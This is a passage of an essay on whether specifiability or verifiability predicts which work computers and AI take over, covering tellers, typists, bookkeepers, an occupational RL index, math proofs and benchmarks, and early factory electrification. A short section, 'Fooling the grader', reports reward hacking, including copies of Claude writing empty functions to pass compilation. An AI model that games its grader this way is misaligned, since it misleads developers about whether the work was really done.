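Bessen similarly points out that jobs grew faster than the labour force in the three broad occupational groups where more than half the workers used computers by 2001. This is compatible with polarisation, because a group can grow while its filing clerks disappear. The growth of low-paid work is a bigger problem for the theory. The 2003 model explains why routine work declines but doesn't treat non-routine manual work separately. That work fell in every decade from 1960 to 1998, though more slowly after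 the 1960s. Cleaners may have kept their jobs because nobody could write rules for cleaning an office, but that doesn't explain why employers would want more of them.

### Bank tellers

Cash machines took over paying out cash and accepting deposits, which were among the easiest office tasks to specify as rules. According to the financial-software firm MX, *The New York Times* reported a forecast in 1973 that the machines would replace up to 75% of tellers. Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, reports that the number of machines per million Americans rose from 31 in 1975 to 1,135 in 2000, and that a transaction cost the bank 27 cents by machine and $1.07 with a teller.

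Yet banks kept employing tellers. Bessen found that the average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and only 13 in 2004, but branches had become cheaper to run, and banks opened 43% more of them in urban areas. Tellers also spent more of their time selling loans and other services to customers they knew, especially small businesses.

This story is weaker evidence that automation creates jobs than economists often suggest. Urban branches went from 20 tellers each to 13, while the number of branches grew by 43%. That left 18.6 tellers for every 20 there had been, so the new branches made up for most of the urban loss but not all of it. Deregulation also contributed by letting banks open more branches. The total number of tellers rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010, according to the University of Michigan. But Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, describes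 the number as broadly stable from 1980. If both are right, most of the growth came in the 1970s, before there were many cash machines.

The number of tellers did then fall, from 502,700 in 2016 to 347,400 in 2024, according to official figures reproduced by CareerPlanner and New Bearings. Oks, who counts only full-time tellers, reports a fall from 332,000 in 2010 to 164,000 in 2022. He blames the smartphone. Cash machines did part of a branch's work, but banking apps removed most of the reasons to visit one. Schickling reports that the share of customers who banked mainly at branches fell from 36% in 2007 to 9% in 2025. He adds that the change also required a law, passed in 2000, that made electronic signatures as valid as ink ones.

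Paying out cash and checking a balance were as easy to write as rules in 1985 as in 2015. Tellers kept their jobs in the first period and lost them in the second because of changes in how banks organised the work and how customers reached banking services.

### Typists

Karpathy gives typing as an example of easily specified work, and few people in the United States still work as typists. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fastest declining occupations* counts 40,400 word processors and typists in 2025, about one in every 4,200 workers, and projects 26,500 for 2035.

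Typists fit his rule less well than they seem to. A typist turned somebody's dictation or handwriting into a clean page. Correcting a draft and printing another copy can be written as rules, and word processors made both almost effortless. But the job also involved understanding speech and reading scrawled handwriting, which can't be reduced to rules in the same way. Autor and colleagues used scrawled handwriting on a cheque as an example of a non-routine task, and noted that speech recognition around 2000 could handle only rudimentary conversation. Hand-written programs never managed the hardest part of the typist's job. The job disappeared anyway because managers started typing their own letters once mistakes were easy to fix. As with mobile banking, much of the work went to the people the worker used to serve.

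Programmers had the opposite experience. Willison quotes D. Richard Hipp, creator of the SQLite database, on the COBOL programmers whom companies once paid to write code for searching large sets of records. The query language SQL let people describe the records they wanted in a line or two, then generated the searching code. Hipp says the programmers' job "just changed a little bit", though he admits he is simplifying a little.

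### Bookkeepers and stock clerks

Bookkeeping is the best case for Karpathy's rule, because computers took over the task and the number of bookkeepers fell. But their pay rose, which is odd given that a cheap machine had just copied their skills. Autor and Thompson (2025) explain this in *Expertise* by comparing bookkeepers with stock clerks, whose work also relied heavily on rules.

| | Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | Stock and inventory clerks |
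|---|---|---|
| Tasks that computers took over | Recording transactions, reconciling bank statements | Checking stock against specifications, calculating prices |
| Tasks that remained | Solving problems and making decisions that need training | Counting, weighing and shelving goods |
| US workers, 1980 and 2018 | 1.62 million, then 1.11 million | 0.54 million, then 1.48 million |
| Hourly pay after inflation, 1980 and 2018 | $13.07, then $18.17 | $14.30, then $12.43 |

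Spreadsheets and accounting software automated the easier part of a bookkeeper's job. The remaining work required more training on average, so fewer people could do it and employers paid them more. In the stockroom, computers automated the harder part. Almost anybody could do what was left, so more people came in and pay fell. MIT Sloan quotes Thompson on a more recent example, taxi drivers, who once needed detailed knowledge of local streets. Satellite navigation made that knowledge unnecessary, so wages fell and many more people became drivers.

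These predictions follow from two assumptions. The first is that expertise is hierarchical, so an expert can do a beginner's tasks but not the reverse. The second is that whoever holds a job must be able to do all of its tasks that machines have not taken over.

To test the idea on 303 occupations, Autor and Thompson scored the expertise of each one using the words in official descriptions of its tasks. Specialists use words that are rare in everyday English and turn up mainly in one subject, so a task described with words like "conduit" scores higher than one described with common words. By this measure, an occupation one standard deviation more expert than another paid about 18% more in 1980 and 36% more in 2018. Strangely, dental assistants score well above computer scientists, and executives score low because their job descriptions are full of vague phrases such as "prepare plans".

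The economists then compared task descriptions from 1977 and 2018, using a language model to match tasks that meant the same thing in different words. When an occupation lost expert tasks, its wages tended to fall relative to those of other occupations and its employment tended to grow. Losing inexpert tasks had the opposite effects. Separately from these changes in expertise, employment rose or fell with the total number of tasks in an occupation. The economists also calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if all its routine tasks of 1977 had disappeared. These calculations predicted the actual changes in both expertise and pay over the next four decades.

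Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible reason for the fall in the number of bookkeepers. Businesses need only so much bookkeeping, so they may have needed fewer bookkeepers once each could do far more. Their model rules this out by assuming that demand responds strongly to price. Their count also leaves out accountants, a separate occupation in the data, so some of the work may have moved to them. And the theory explains little about cases like mobile banking, in which customers stop needing the bundle of tasks at all. Even so, it explains why two kinds of clerk with similarly rule-bound work fared so differently, which specifiability alone cannot explain.

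### A forecast or hindsight?

People made the forecast early enough for it to be useful. Autor and colleagues trace many of their ideas to Simon's 1960 essay. In 1965 the economic historian Robert Heilbroner, whom Autor quotes, wrote that computers threatened the office worker's skills of "sorting, filing, checking, calculating, remembering, comparing, okaying". The list accurately describes what computers went on to do, but Heilbroner was wrong to expect that human labour itself would become redundant. The management writer Peter Drucker had made a better prediction in 1954, that the new machines would require huge numbers of highly trained people to design, maintain and direct them.

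The statistical evidence came much later. Autor and colleagues published in 2003, after most of the change they described had happened, and they chose their measures knowing roughly how things had turned out. Their use of 1960 data reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. They also didn't test whether the routineness of work was a better predictor than, say, how easily a firm could move the work abroad. Karpathy chose specifiability in 2025, with four decades of results to look back on, and this evidence doesn't go far enough to support calling it "most predictive".

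His rule predicts well which tasks computers took over. Predicting what happened to jobs also required facts about demand, the difficulty of the remaining work and whether customers would do the work themselves, and few of those were obvious in 1980. Someone who uses verifiability to forecast the effects of AI will need to find the same kinds of facts before those effects appear.

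## Does AI take the work whose results can be checked?

In Karpathy's forecast for AI, verifiability plays the role that specifiability played for hand-written software. He describes it as the extent to which an AI can "practice" a task. He says the task must be resettable (the AI can start a new attempt), efficient (it can make many attempts), and rewardable (an automatic process can score every attempt).

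Go meets all three conditions. A computer can clear the board instantly, play millions of games and work out from the rules who won. Negotiating a merger meets none of them, because nobody can run the talks again from the start, each attempt takes months, and directors may still disagree years later about whether the deal was good. Much work falls in between. Teaching can be scored by exam results, for example, but each class provides only one score a year.

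Karpathy's examples of verifiable things include mathematics, code and the time people spend watching videos. A website can measure that time exactly, but few viewers would say they want to watch for longer. A task is therefore verifiable only relative to some score, which may be a poor measure of what people care about.

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, makes a bolder claim. According to his "verifier's law", the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and the two are "proportional". The law also predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. He breaks verifiability into five conditions:

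- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- A computer can check many solutions at the same time.
- The check tracks the real quality of a solution closely, with little noise.
- The check can rank solutions from better to worse, rather than only pass or fail them.

One of Wei's examples is the puzzle of finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons with sides of length one. Everyone agrees that smaller is better, and a computer can measure thousands of proposed arrangements in moments. The size of the outer hexagon is exactly what matters in the puzzle, so measuring it gives a score without noise that can rank any two arrangements. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best ones, does well on puzzles like this.

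Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and nearly all the popular ones of the past ten years meet his first four conditions. But he also notes that a benchmark that failed those conditions would struggle to become popular. There are therefore few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison, so we can't tell from AI's success on the easy-to-check ones whether being easy to check was the cause. "Proportional" is also imprecise, since verifiability has no unit of measurement.

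### What a check costs

The main reason to expect something like Wei's law is that reinforcement learning may have to check many attempts to find a few successes. Suppose a model succeeds at a type of problem 1% of the time. In 1,000 attempts it will succeed about 10 times, and reinforcement learning then makes whatever it did in those 10 attempts more likely. If a program can test an attempt in one second, finding the 10 successes takes less than 17 minutes on one computer. If an expert has to spend an hour on each attempt, finding them takes 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work.

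Developers also need many different problems, or the model will learn only one. With 10,000 problems and 1,000 attempts at each, testing every attempt with a program takes 10 million seconds, which 1,000 computers can finish in under three hours. Marking the same attempts takes experts 10 million hours, or about 5,000 working years for one person. Developers have to pay for the early stage before costs fall as the model improves. At a 10% success rate, the expert marks 10 attempts for every success instead of 100.

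Even when results are easy to check, the model must sometimes succeed in order to learn. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, then 1,000 attempts will almost certainly all fail, and even a perfect grader will have nothing to reward. Wei's last condition helps because it allows partial success to be rewarded. A program that passes seven tests out of ten can get a higher reward than one that passes two, so the model can learn before it succeeds completely. The need for some initial success also explains why reinforcement learning took off on top of language models, which can already solve some problems after training on text.

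Kim's *Rethinking Verifiability* distinguishes two situations that are both called "verifiable." In the first, the problem comes with its own check, such as the tests in a coding task, and a system can keep searching until a solution passes. In the second, developers train a model on a collection of related problems with an answer key and rely on the skill carrying over to new ones. Nobody could train a model to prove a famous conjecture just by having it try the conjecture over and over. Competition mathematics belongs to the second kind, because a computer with the answer key can mark an entry instantly, but without the key, checking an answer is almost as hard as working it out.

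This makes more jobs verifiable than they seem. An insurer could train a model by checking its decisions against settled claims, even though a new claim has no known answer yet. The firm would still need somebody to check the model's decision on the new claim, or a good reason to trust it.

### Scoring 17,951 tasks

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, turned the idea into a score for every occupation in the United States. They used the O\*NET database, which lists 17,951 tasks across 894 occupations, and wrote instructions for a language model to rate how feasible it would be to train an AI on each task by reinforcement learning. The model first gives a zero to any task that needs a physical body, which is 43.9% of tasks in the current version of the paper. It then scores the rest from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions.

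| Dimension | A high score means | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | A program can check the result with certainty | 4.5 |
| Simulability | A computer can reproduce the setting cheaply | 5.4 |
| Observability | All the relevant information is in digital form | 5.5 |
| Variability | One instance of the task is much like the next | 3.7 |
| Decision depth | The task takes one step, not dozens that depend on each other | 4.4 |
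| Feedback | Signals about performance come often and are specific | 4.6 |
| Tool access | Software can do the task through text commands, without clicking through screens | 6.1 |
| Tangible output | The work leaves a finished product to grade | 6.4 |

The averages are for tasks that passed the screen in the paper's first version, which used an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the rater. The index rescales the mean of a task's eight scores, written *S̄*, so that it runs from 0 to 100:

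$$RL = \frac{\bar{S} - 1}{9} \times 100$$

A task with the average score on every dimension has a mean of 5.075, so its index is 4.075 ÷ 9 × 100, or about 45. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by importance. For example, a job with one digital task that scored 60 and one physical task that scored 0 would score 40 if the digital task were twice as important.

In the first version, data entry keyers scored highest, at 71, followed by correspondence clerks (who answer customers' letters) and proofreaders, both at 69. The rest of the top ten were credit checkers, payroll clerks, statistical assistants, brokerage clerks, order clerks, insurance claims clerks and bookkeeping clerks. Dishwashers, stonemasons, paperhangers and carpenters' helpers all scored zero because all their tasks are physical. Among broad groups, office and administrative work averaged 49,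 computer and mathematical work 47, and construction 8.

The ranking seems fairly robust, but the scores themselves seem less so. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink repeated the exercise with three newer models, the occupation scores from any two of them correlated at 0.965 or higher. But the average digital task scored 52 with two of the models and 60 with the third, so a score of 60 does not mean "60% automatable".

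The index also differs from Karpathy's argument in how it combines the dimensions. His three conditions are all necessary, since a system that can make a million attempts learns nothing if no one can score them. The index averages the scores, so a high score on one dimension can make up for a low score on another. A task with the lowest possible score for verification and perfect scores on everything else would get 87.5, well above any occupation on the list. The paper defends equal weights by arguing that a task that can be verified but not simulated is no easier to train on than one that can be simulated but not verified. That argument supports multiplying the scores better than it supports averaging them. The choice may matter little in practice, because the dimensions mostly rise and fall together, and a single common factor accounts for 69% of the variation.

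### Comparison with older measures

Earlier measures of exposure to AI estimate what existing models can help with. In the best known, *GPTs are GPTs* (2024) by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues assesses whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without loss of quality. Across all occupations, the two measures have a correlation of 0.91, but most of that agreement is about which jobs require physical work. Among digital tasks, the correlation drops to 0.38. The first version of Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's paper reported it as 0.15.

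The drop depends heavily on who labelled the older data. Those figures use GPT-4's labels. With labels from people, the correlation among digital tasks is −0.10, or roughly no relationship. The two sets of labels can differ greatly. People rated the exposure of medical transcriptionists, who type up doctors' recordings, at 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, while GPT-4 rated it at 0.87. Two measures that both rely on language models may agree partly because the models have similar tendencies. The new index probably measures something different about desk work, but it is unclear how different.

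Some occupations score high on one measure and low on the other. Chief executives, musicians and microbiologists do plenty of work that a language model can speed up, but their results are hard to check. Railway conductors and nuclear reactor operators do little with text, but they can quickly tell from their instruments whether something has gone wrong. Each group contains 48 occupations, and together they account for fewer than 9% of the jobs in the data. The first group earned about $123,000 on average in 2022 and the second about $76,000.

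For the other 91% of jobs, the two measures agree on whether exposure is above or below the median, so figures for the whole workforce will rarely show which measure predicts better. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink made an early attempt using job advertisements. After ChatGPT came out, occupations that scored one standard deviation higher on their index had about 2.9% fewer openings than otherwise expected. The result was only marginally significant (p = 0.085), and the gap began only in late 2024, a year before the data ended.

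The index can't serve as evidence for Karpathy's thesis because its rating instructions are based on that thesis. According to those instructions, reinforcement learning works best on tasks with verifiable outcomes and settings that a computer can simulate, and the rater should count methods that might plausibly arrive within five years. No panel of human experts has yet checked the ratings. A feasible task may also not be worth automating, especially where wages are low. The index does provide a forecast made before most of the results are in, which economists looking back at computers did not have.

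### The problem with the clerks

Data entry and payroll clerks would also be near the top of a list based on specifiability. Nearly every specifiable task is also verifiable, because if people can write a task down as rules, a computer can run the rules and compare the result with anybody's answer. If AI replaces payroll clerks over the next few years, both predictors will have been right, so we won't learn from that case which one to use.

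There is also some double counting of work that ordinary software already does. Software took over the calculations in payroll offices long ago, and the remaining clerks spend more of their time on what it could not handle, such as a missing timesheet or an angry employee. A job description that still lists working out wages may make the job look more exposed to AI than it is.

Specifiability and verifiability lead to different predictions about tasks where people can recognise a right answer but can't write down how to find one, such as playing Go, proving theorems and writing most programs. A forecaster using specifiability would have expected people to keep this work, while one using verifiability would have expected AI to take it early.

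### Mathematics and code

Mathematics is the best evidence that AI takes the work whose results can be checked. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a computer checks every step, so a model can attempt a proof any number of times and have each attempt checked reliably. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

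A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read the proof. Without a mechanical check, mathematicians might have argued about it for years. People still had to confirm that the statement at the top was the Riemann hypothesis and not something easier, but that statement is short.

The proof supports Karpathy's suggestion that AI could pass the best human experts where answers can be checked. It is less clear that checking alone was enough, because Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Other results from the same month needed less invention. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model took 30 hours to translate the existing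 human proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer could check.

One proof can't establish a trend, but broader measures also suggest that AI is improving quickly at work whose results can be checked. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of AI ability and found that progress had sped up on three. The speedup came around the time developers began using much more reinforcement learning and releasing "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. These models improved roughly two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. All three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work whose results are harder to check.

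WeirdML, the measure that showed no acceleration, tests how well models write code for unusual machine-learning problems, and a computer scores the results automatically. By Wei's conditions, it should have been easy to train models to do well on it, so the result counts against a simple version of the thesis. But models get only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained them for such conditions. There was also only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so a real acceleration might not have shown up. Even when results are easy to check, developers still have to do the training. Part of the progress in mathematics and code reflects how much effort AI companies have put into those subjects, although they chose them partly because the answers are easy to check.

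Results from inside OpenAI are even harder to explain by verifiability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, perform in the company's own research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents succeeded without help in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Developers can test such code for both correctness and speed, so it would not rank last if success depended only on verifiability. A shortage of computing power probably doesn't explain the result, since Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that researchers were spending up to $23,000 a day on agents. The coding tasks may be harder, or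 may require knowing a lot about the company's other systems. Karpathy named context as something that holds AI back, and it seems to matter here even though the results are easy to check.

Researchers call this uneven ability the "jagged frontier". Karpathy thinks verifiability drives it. Verifiability explains the largest contrasts, such as a model that can prove a famous theorem but struggles to plan a research project. It explains much less about why a model does well at one kind of coding and badly at another.

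### Work that people have to judge

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on work that no program can score. The agents were given real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and people judged whether each result was at least as good as the professional's. Most of the team came from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for two other leading models.

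These results rule out the strong version of the thesis, in which AI improves only where a computer can mark the work. They are compatible with a weaker version, in which hard-to-check work improves later or more slowly. The freelance projects are also easier to judge than most managers' daily work, because each one produces a finished file that a client can look at and the judges can compare with a professional's version. An employer who used the best model would still have to reject almost six projects in ten, and would need a person to identify them.

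METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tested both kinds of work. It measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that horizons on METR's mostly software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

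The doubling rate is more reliable than the horizon lengths in hours. METR times people on the same tasks, and those times are uncertain, partly because METR's averages leave out people who tried and failed. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with that uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

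Kinniment and colleagues also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability and METR's researchers graded the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were graded "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Presumably a design can clear the bar without METR wanting to use it. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

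METR can continually track progress on checkable tasks with automatic scores, but for test design it relies on the opinions of a few busy researchers. Better experiments may not fix this imbalance. Matt Putz, a contributor to the METR report, expects trends on hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America. Some of AI's apparent lag in judgement may therefore come from the difficulty of measuring it.

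Ordinary office work is messier than either kind of test. EconoTimes reports that in October 2026, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Those are large gains for seven months, but a model with a 27-hour horizon should complete four-hour tasks easily. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons based on METR's method are 33 times as long as those OpenAI sees internally and 41 times as long as Google's.

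Verifiability may explain the gap, because benchmark tasks have a definite right answer, unlike many assignments from colleagues. But benchmark tasks also come with full instructions and don't require knowing what a team has already tried, which could also explain the gap. These figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### When checking is harder than doing

Karpathy's argument works best for tasks like Sudoku, which is much quicker to check than to solve. Wei gives examples of the opposite. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and someone could invent a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Many scientific hypotheses and most business strategies are also quicker to propose than to test. For such tasks, AI speeds up the proposing but not the testing.

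Even in software, some checks are much harder than others. A programmer can easily confirm a security flaw once somebody has pointed it out, but confirming that a program has no such flaws means ruling out every possible attack. A model could learn to write code that passes every test its developers thought of but might still be unsafe.

One reply is that people can choose what form of answer to accept. A client who can't tell whether a program is safe can ask for a simpler one, or for one with a proof attached. Mathematicians did something similar when they moved from proofs in prose, which take experts months to referee, to proofs in Lean. Wei points out that preparation can also make checking easier, as when an examiner writes an answer key or a programmer writes tests before the work starts. Redesigning a task takes money and effort, as it did when banks issued magnetic cards for cash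 machines, so it will probably happen first where there is a lot of similar work to do.

### Fooling the grader

A model trained on a score learns to score well, which may not be the same as doing the job. In one small example, some copies of Claude wrote empty functions to get Bun to compile. Sumner caught those, but nobody reads most of what a model writes during training.

A small error in the grader can do a lot of harm when success is rare. If the model that succeeds once in 100 attempts has a grader that wrongly passes 1% of failures, 1,000 attempts will produce 10 successes and 990 failures, about 10 of which will pass. About half of the attempts the model learns from are then failures. The harm grows if one kind of failure always passes, because training makes that failure more common each time it passes.

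Wei's condition about noise is meant to exclude such tasks, so the objection doesn't refute his law, but the law covers less work than it seemed to. A proof checker is extremely hard to fool. Tests for ordinary software are weaker. In the new Bun, more than a million checks still missed 19 faults. Outside mathematics and software, human employees have often learned to game the scores that companies already collect, such as sales closed or support calls ended quickly.

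### Rubrics and AI judges

Developers are also finding ways to score work that had no automatic check. One is a rubric, a list of specific points that a good answer should contain. A rubric for a legal memo might include citing the leading case, giving the right deadline and mentioning the strongest argument for the other side. Another language model then scores the answer on each point. Kim suggests giving this second model information that the model being trained does not have, such as an expert's solution, since comparing an answer with a good one is easier than assessing it on its own.

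If this works well, AI can be trained to do a much wider range of jobs. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink built that expectation into their index by telling the rater that reinforcement learning is feasible for subjective tasks if developers can break them into verifiable criteria. But a model can learn to fool an AI judge, and a rubric covers only what its writer thought to include, so a memo could satisfy every point and still give the client bad advice.

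Rubrics also make it harder to use verifiability to forecast what AI will automate. Karpathy presents verifiability as a feature of tasks, but it increasingly depends on how much developers will spend on building graders. Taken too far, the thesis becomes the claim that AI will automate whatever AI companies manage to train it to do, which is hard to dispute and little help to someone choosing a career. To avoid this, a forecaster has to say in advance which tasks are checkable.

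The same issue affects how to interpret the Remote Labor Index. Models may have improved at freelance projects because skills learned on mathematics and code carried over, or because developers trained them on similar projects scored with rubrics and AI judges. Verifiability matters less than Karpathy thought if skills carried over, but if the rubrics were responsible, he was right about the mechanism and underestimated its reach. AI companies don't publish full lists of what they train on, so outsiders can't tell which explanation matters more.

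### Physical work

Dishwashers and floor layers score zero on Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index because it covers only training that happens inside software, and the paper deliberately leaves out robots. The zeros are unrelated to whether the work can be checked. A camera can probably detect whether a plate is clean, and a spirit level shows whether a floor is flat.

The difficult conditions for a robot are resetting and efficiency. If washing a plate and fetching another dirty one takes a minute, 1,000 attempts take one robot almost 17 hours, compared with 17 minutes for 1,000 one-second software tests, and the robot will break some plates. Developers can avoid this by training in simulation, where thousands of virtual robots practise at once and nothing breaks, but the skill then has to work with real water and grease. General-purpose models are starting to help as well. Anthropic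 lists "substantial progress on robotics evaluations" among the results for its November 2026 models. If training in simulation carries over reliably to real kitchens and building sites, some of the jobs that now score zero could be easier to train for than a chief executive's, because people can agree much more easily on whether a plate is clean than on whether a strategy was wise.

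## Why did electric motors take decades to speed up productivity growth?

Forecasting which tasks AI can do is not enough to predict how soon it will make a whole economy more productive. People who expect a long wait usually point to electricity. Thomas Edison started selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably used it to drive machinery the following year, but productivity growth in American manufacturing did not clearly speed up until about 1920. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, used engineering journals from the period to work out what happened in between.

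### Four ways to drive a factory

In most factories of the early 1880s, one steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. It turned a long metal shaft that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and then down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the main shaft. The whole system turned from morning to night, even when few machines were in use, and a fault in the engine could stop the entire factory. Workers also lost a lot of time tightening stretched belts and filling oilers, which numbered in the thousands in a large plant.

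The first electric factories kept the shafts and belts and changed only the engine. In 1895 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, visited the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, which had previously run on water and steam. By then, overhead wires brought it power from a distant hydroelectric plant upriver. The motors stood in the basement near the old engines, and belts connected them to the mill's shafts. One motor drove 1,200 looms and another drove 500. The purchase was sensible because it gave the mill cheap power, but the looms stayed in the same places. Some factories kept this arrangement for decades, including a shoe factory in Maine that used it until 1962.

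During the 1890s, manufacturers began to give each group of machines its own motor and short shaft, which was called group drive. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning 5,260 feet of shafting, or about 120 feet each. One department could now shut down while the others kept working, and a breakdown stopped only one group of machines. Architects also had more freedom. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with shops in six wings at right angles to the main building, which would have been very awkward to power by belt. Group drive typically saved 20% to 25% of the coal, but fuel made up only 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so the saving was less than 1% of the total.

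The last step was unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Without overhead shafts, managers could arrange machines in the order the work passed through them. Cranes could travel where the belts had been, and skylights could let in daylight. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same floor space. A growing firm could add a department without rehanging any shafts.

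Unit drive needed far more motor capacity than sharing motors between machines. Ten machines that each need 5 horsepower at their peak but average only 1 can share a motor of about 10 horsepower, because they rarely all peak together. Giving each machine its own motor takes 50 horsepower in total. Manufacturers who paid for the extra motors cared more about output than about power. Crocker reported in 1901 that electric drive often raised output by 20% to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. But he had co-founded an electric motor company, and satisfied customers were probably the most likely to report their results, so the average factory may well have gained less.

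### The delay in the figures

Around 1900, steam engines provided about 80% of the capacity for driving factory machinery, but by 1929 electric motors provided about 78%. The table uses Devine's figures to compare the spread of motors with productivity in US manufacturing (1879 = 100).

| | 1889 | 1899 | 1909 | 1919 | 1929 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric share of drive capacity | Under 1% | Under 5% | Nearly 25% | 53% | 78% |
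| Output per hour | 127 | 146 | 167 | 187 | 322 |
| Output per unit of capital | 78 | 70 | 59 | 49 | 75 |

Output per hour grew by 1.3% a year from 1889 to 1919 and by 3.1% a year from 1919 to 1953. Within the later period, growth was about 5.6% a year in the 1920s and 2.1% after that. Output per unit of capital halved between 1879 and 1919, as manufacturers bought equipment faster than they raised production. It then recovered, reaching an index value of 118 by 1953. In the 1920s, factories raised output by 64% with only 8% more capital and 5% fewer hours.

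The slow spread of motors can't fully explain the delay. Between 1899 and 1919, motors went from less than a twentieth of factory drive capacity to more than half, but productivity growth did not increase. Devine's explanation is that most factories had not yet changed their layout, and that unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, became the usual arrangement only in the 1920s. Nobody surveyed factory layouts at the time, so he infers this from engineers' debates, the design of machines and the growth of electricity companies. Consistent with his account, horsepower per unit of capital was roughly flat from 1889 to 1919 and then rose by more than a third in ten years, as we would expect if firms were buying a motor for every machine.

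In a 1990 article, "The Dynamo and the Computer", the economic historian Paul David gave the best-known explanation of why owners waited so long to rebuild. Pethokoukis (2023), in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, quotes him as blaming the "unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants" designed for water and steam. Owners had already paid for their steam mills, so a working mill had to cover only its running costs, while a new factory had to save enough to cover the whole cost of building it. Architects and engineers also had to work out new designs separately for many industries and places, and it took years to build up a workforce who knew how.

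Other businesses had to change too. Toolmakers had built their machines to run off belts, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their products for unit drive. Factories generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity in 1909, but by 1919 electricity companies supplied 57% of it, which gave small firms access to power without their own generators. The Detroit Edison Company lent motors to manufacturers and installed them for free, because customers who simply plugged them in might not have become more productive.

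There is also a mathematical reason for a late payoff. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, points out that a cost-saving technology adds most to productivity growth only after it has passed the halfway mark. A simple model shows why. Let *s* be the share of output that would come from redesigned factories, *k* the fraction of working hours that redesign saves, and *r* the speed of adoption. If *s* follows the usual S-shaped curve, slow at both ends and fast in the middle, redesign adds this much to the growth of output per hour:

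$$g = \frac{k\,r\,s(1-s)}{1-ks}$$

Suppose redesign lets the same workers produce 25% more, the middle of Crocker's range. Each unit then takes 20% fewer hours, so *k* is 0.2. A value of 0.15 for *r* roughly matches the spread of motors from 1899 to 1919. When 5% of output comes from redesigned factories, redesign adds 0.14 percentage points a year to growth. When just over half does, it adds 0.84 points, nearly six times as much.

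This explains the timing of the surge better than its size. A 25% gain in every factory would have raised output per hour by 25%, but in the 1920s it rose by 72%. Some firms may have gained much more than Crocker's range, though other changes surely contributed. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* mentions new limits on immigration, which made labour more expensive and led employers to hire fewer, better workers. Trained workers could then use the independence that separate motors gave them.

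### The same motors in other countries

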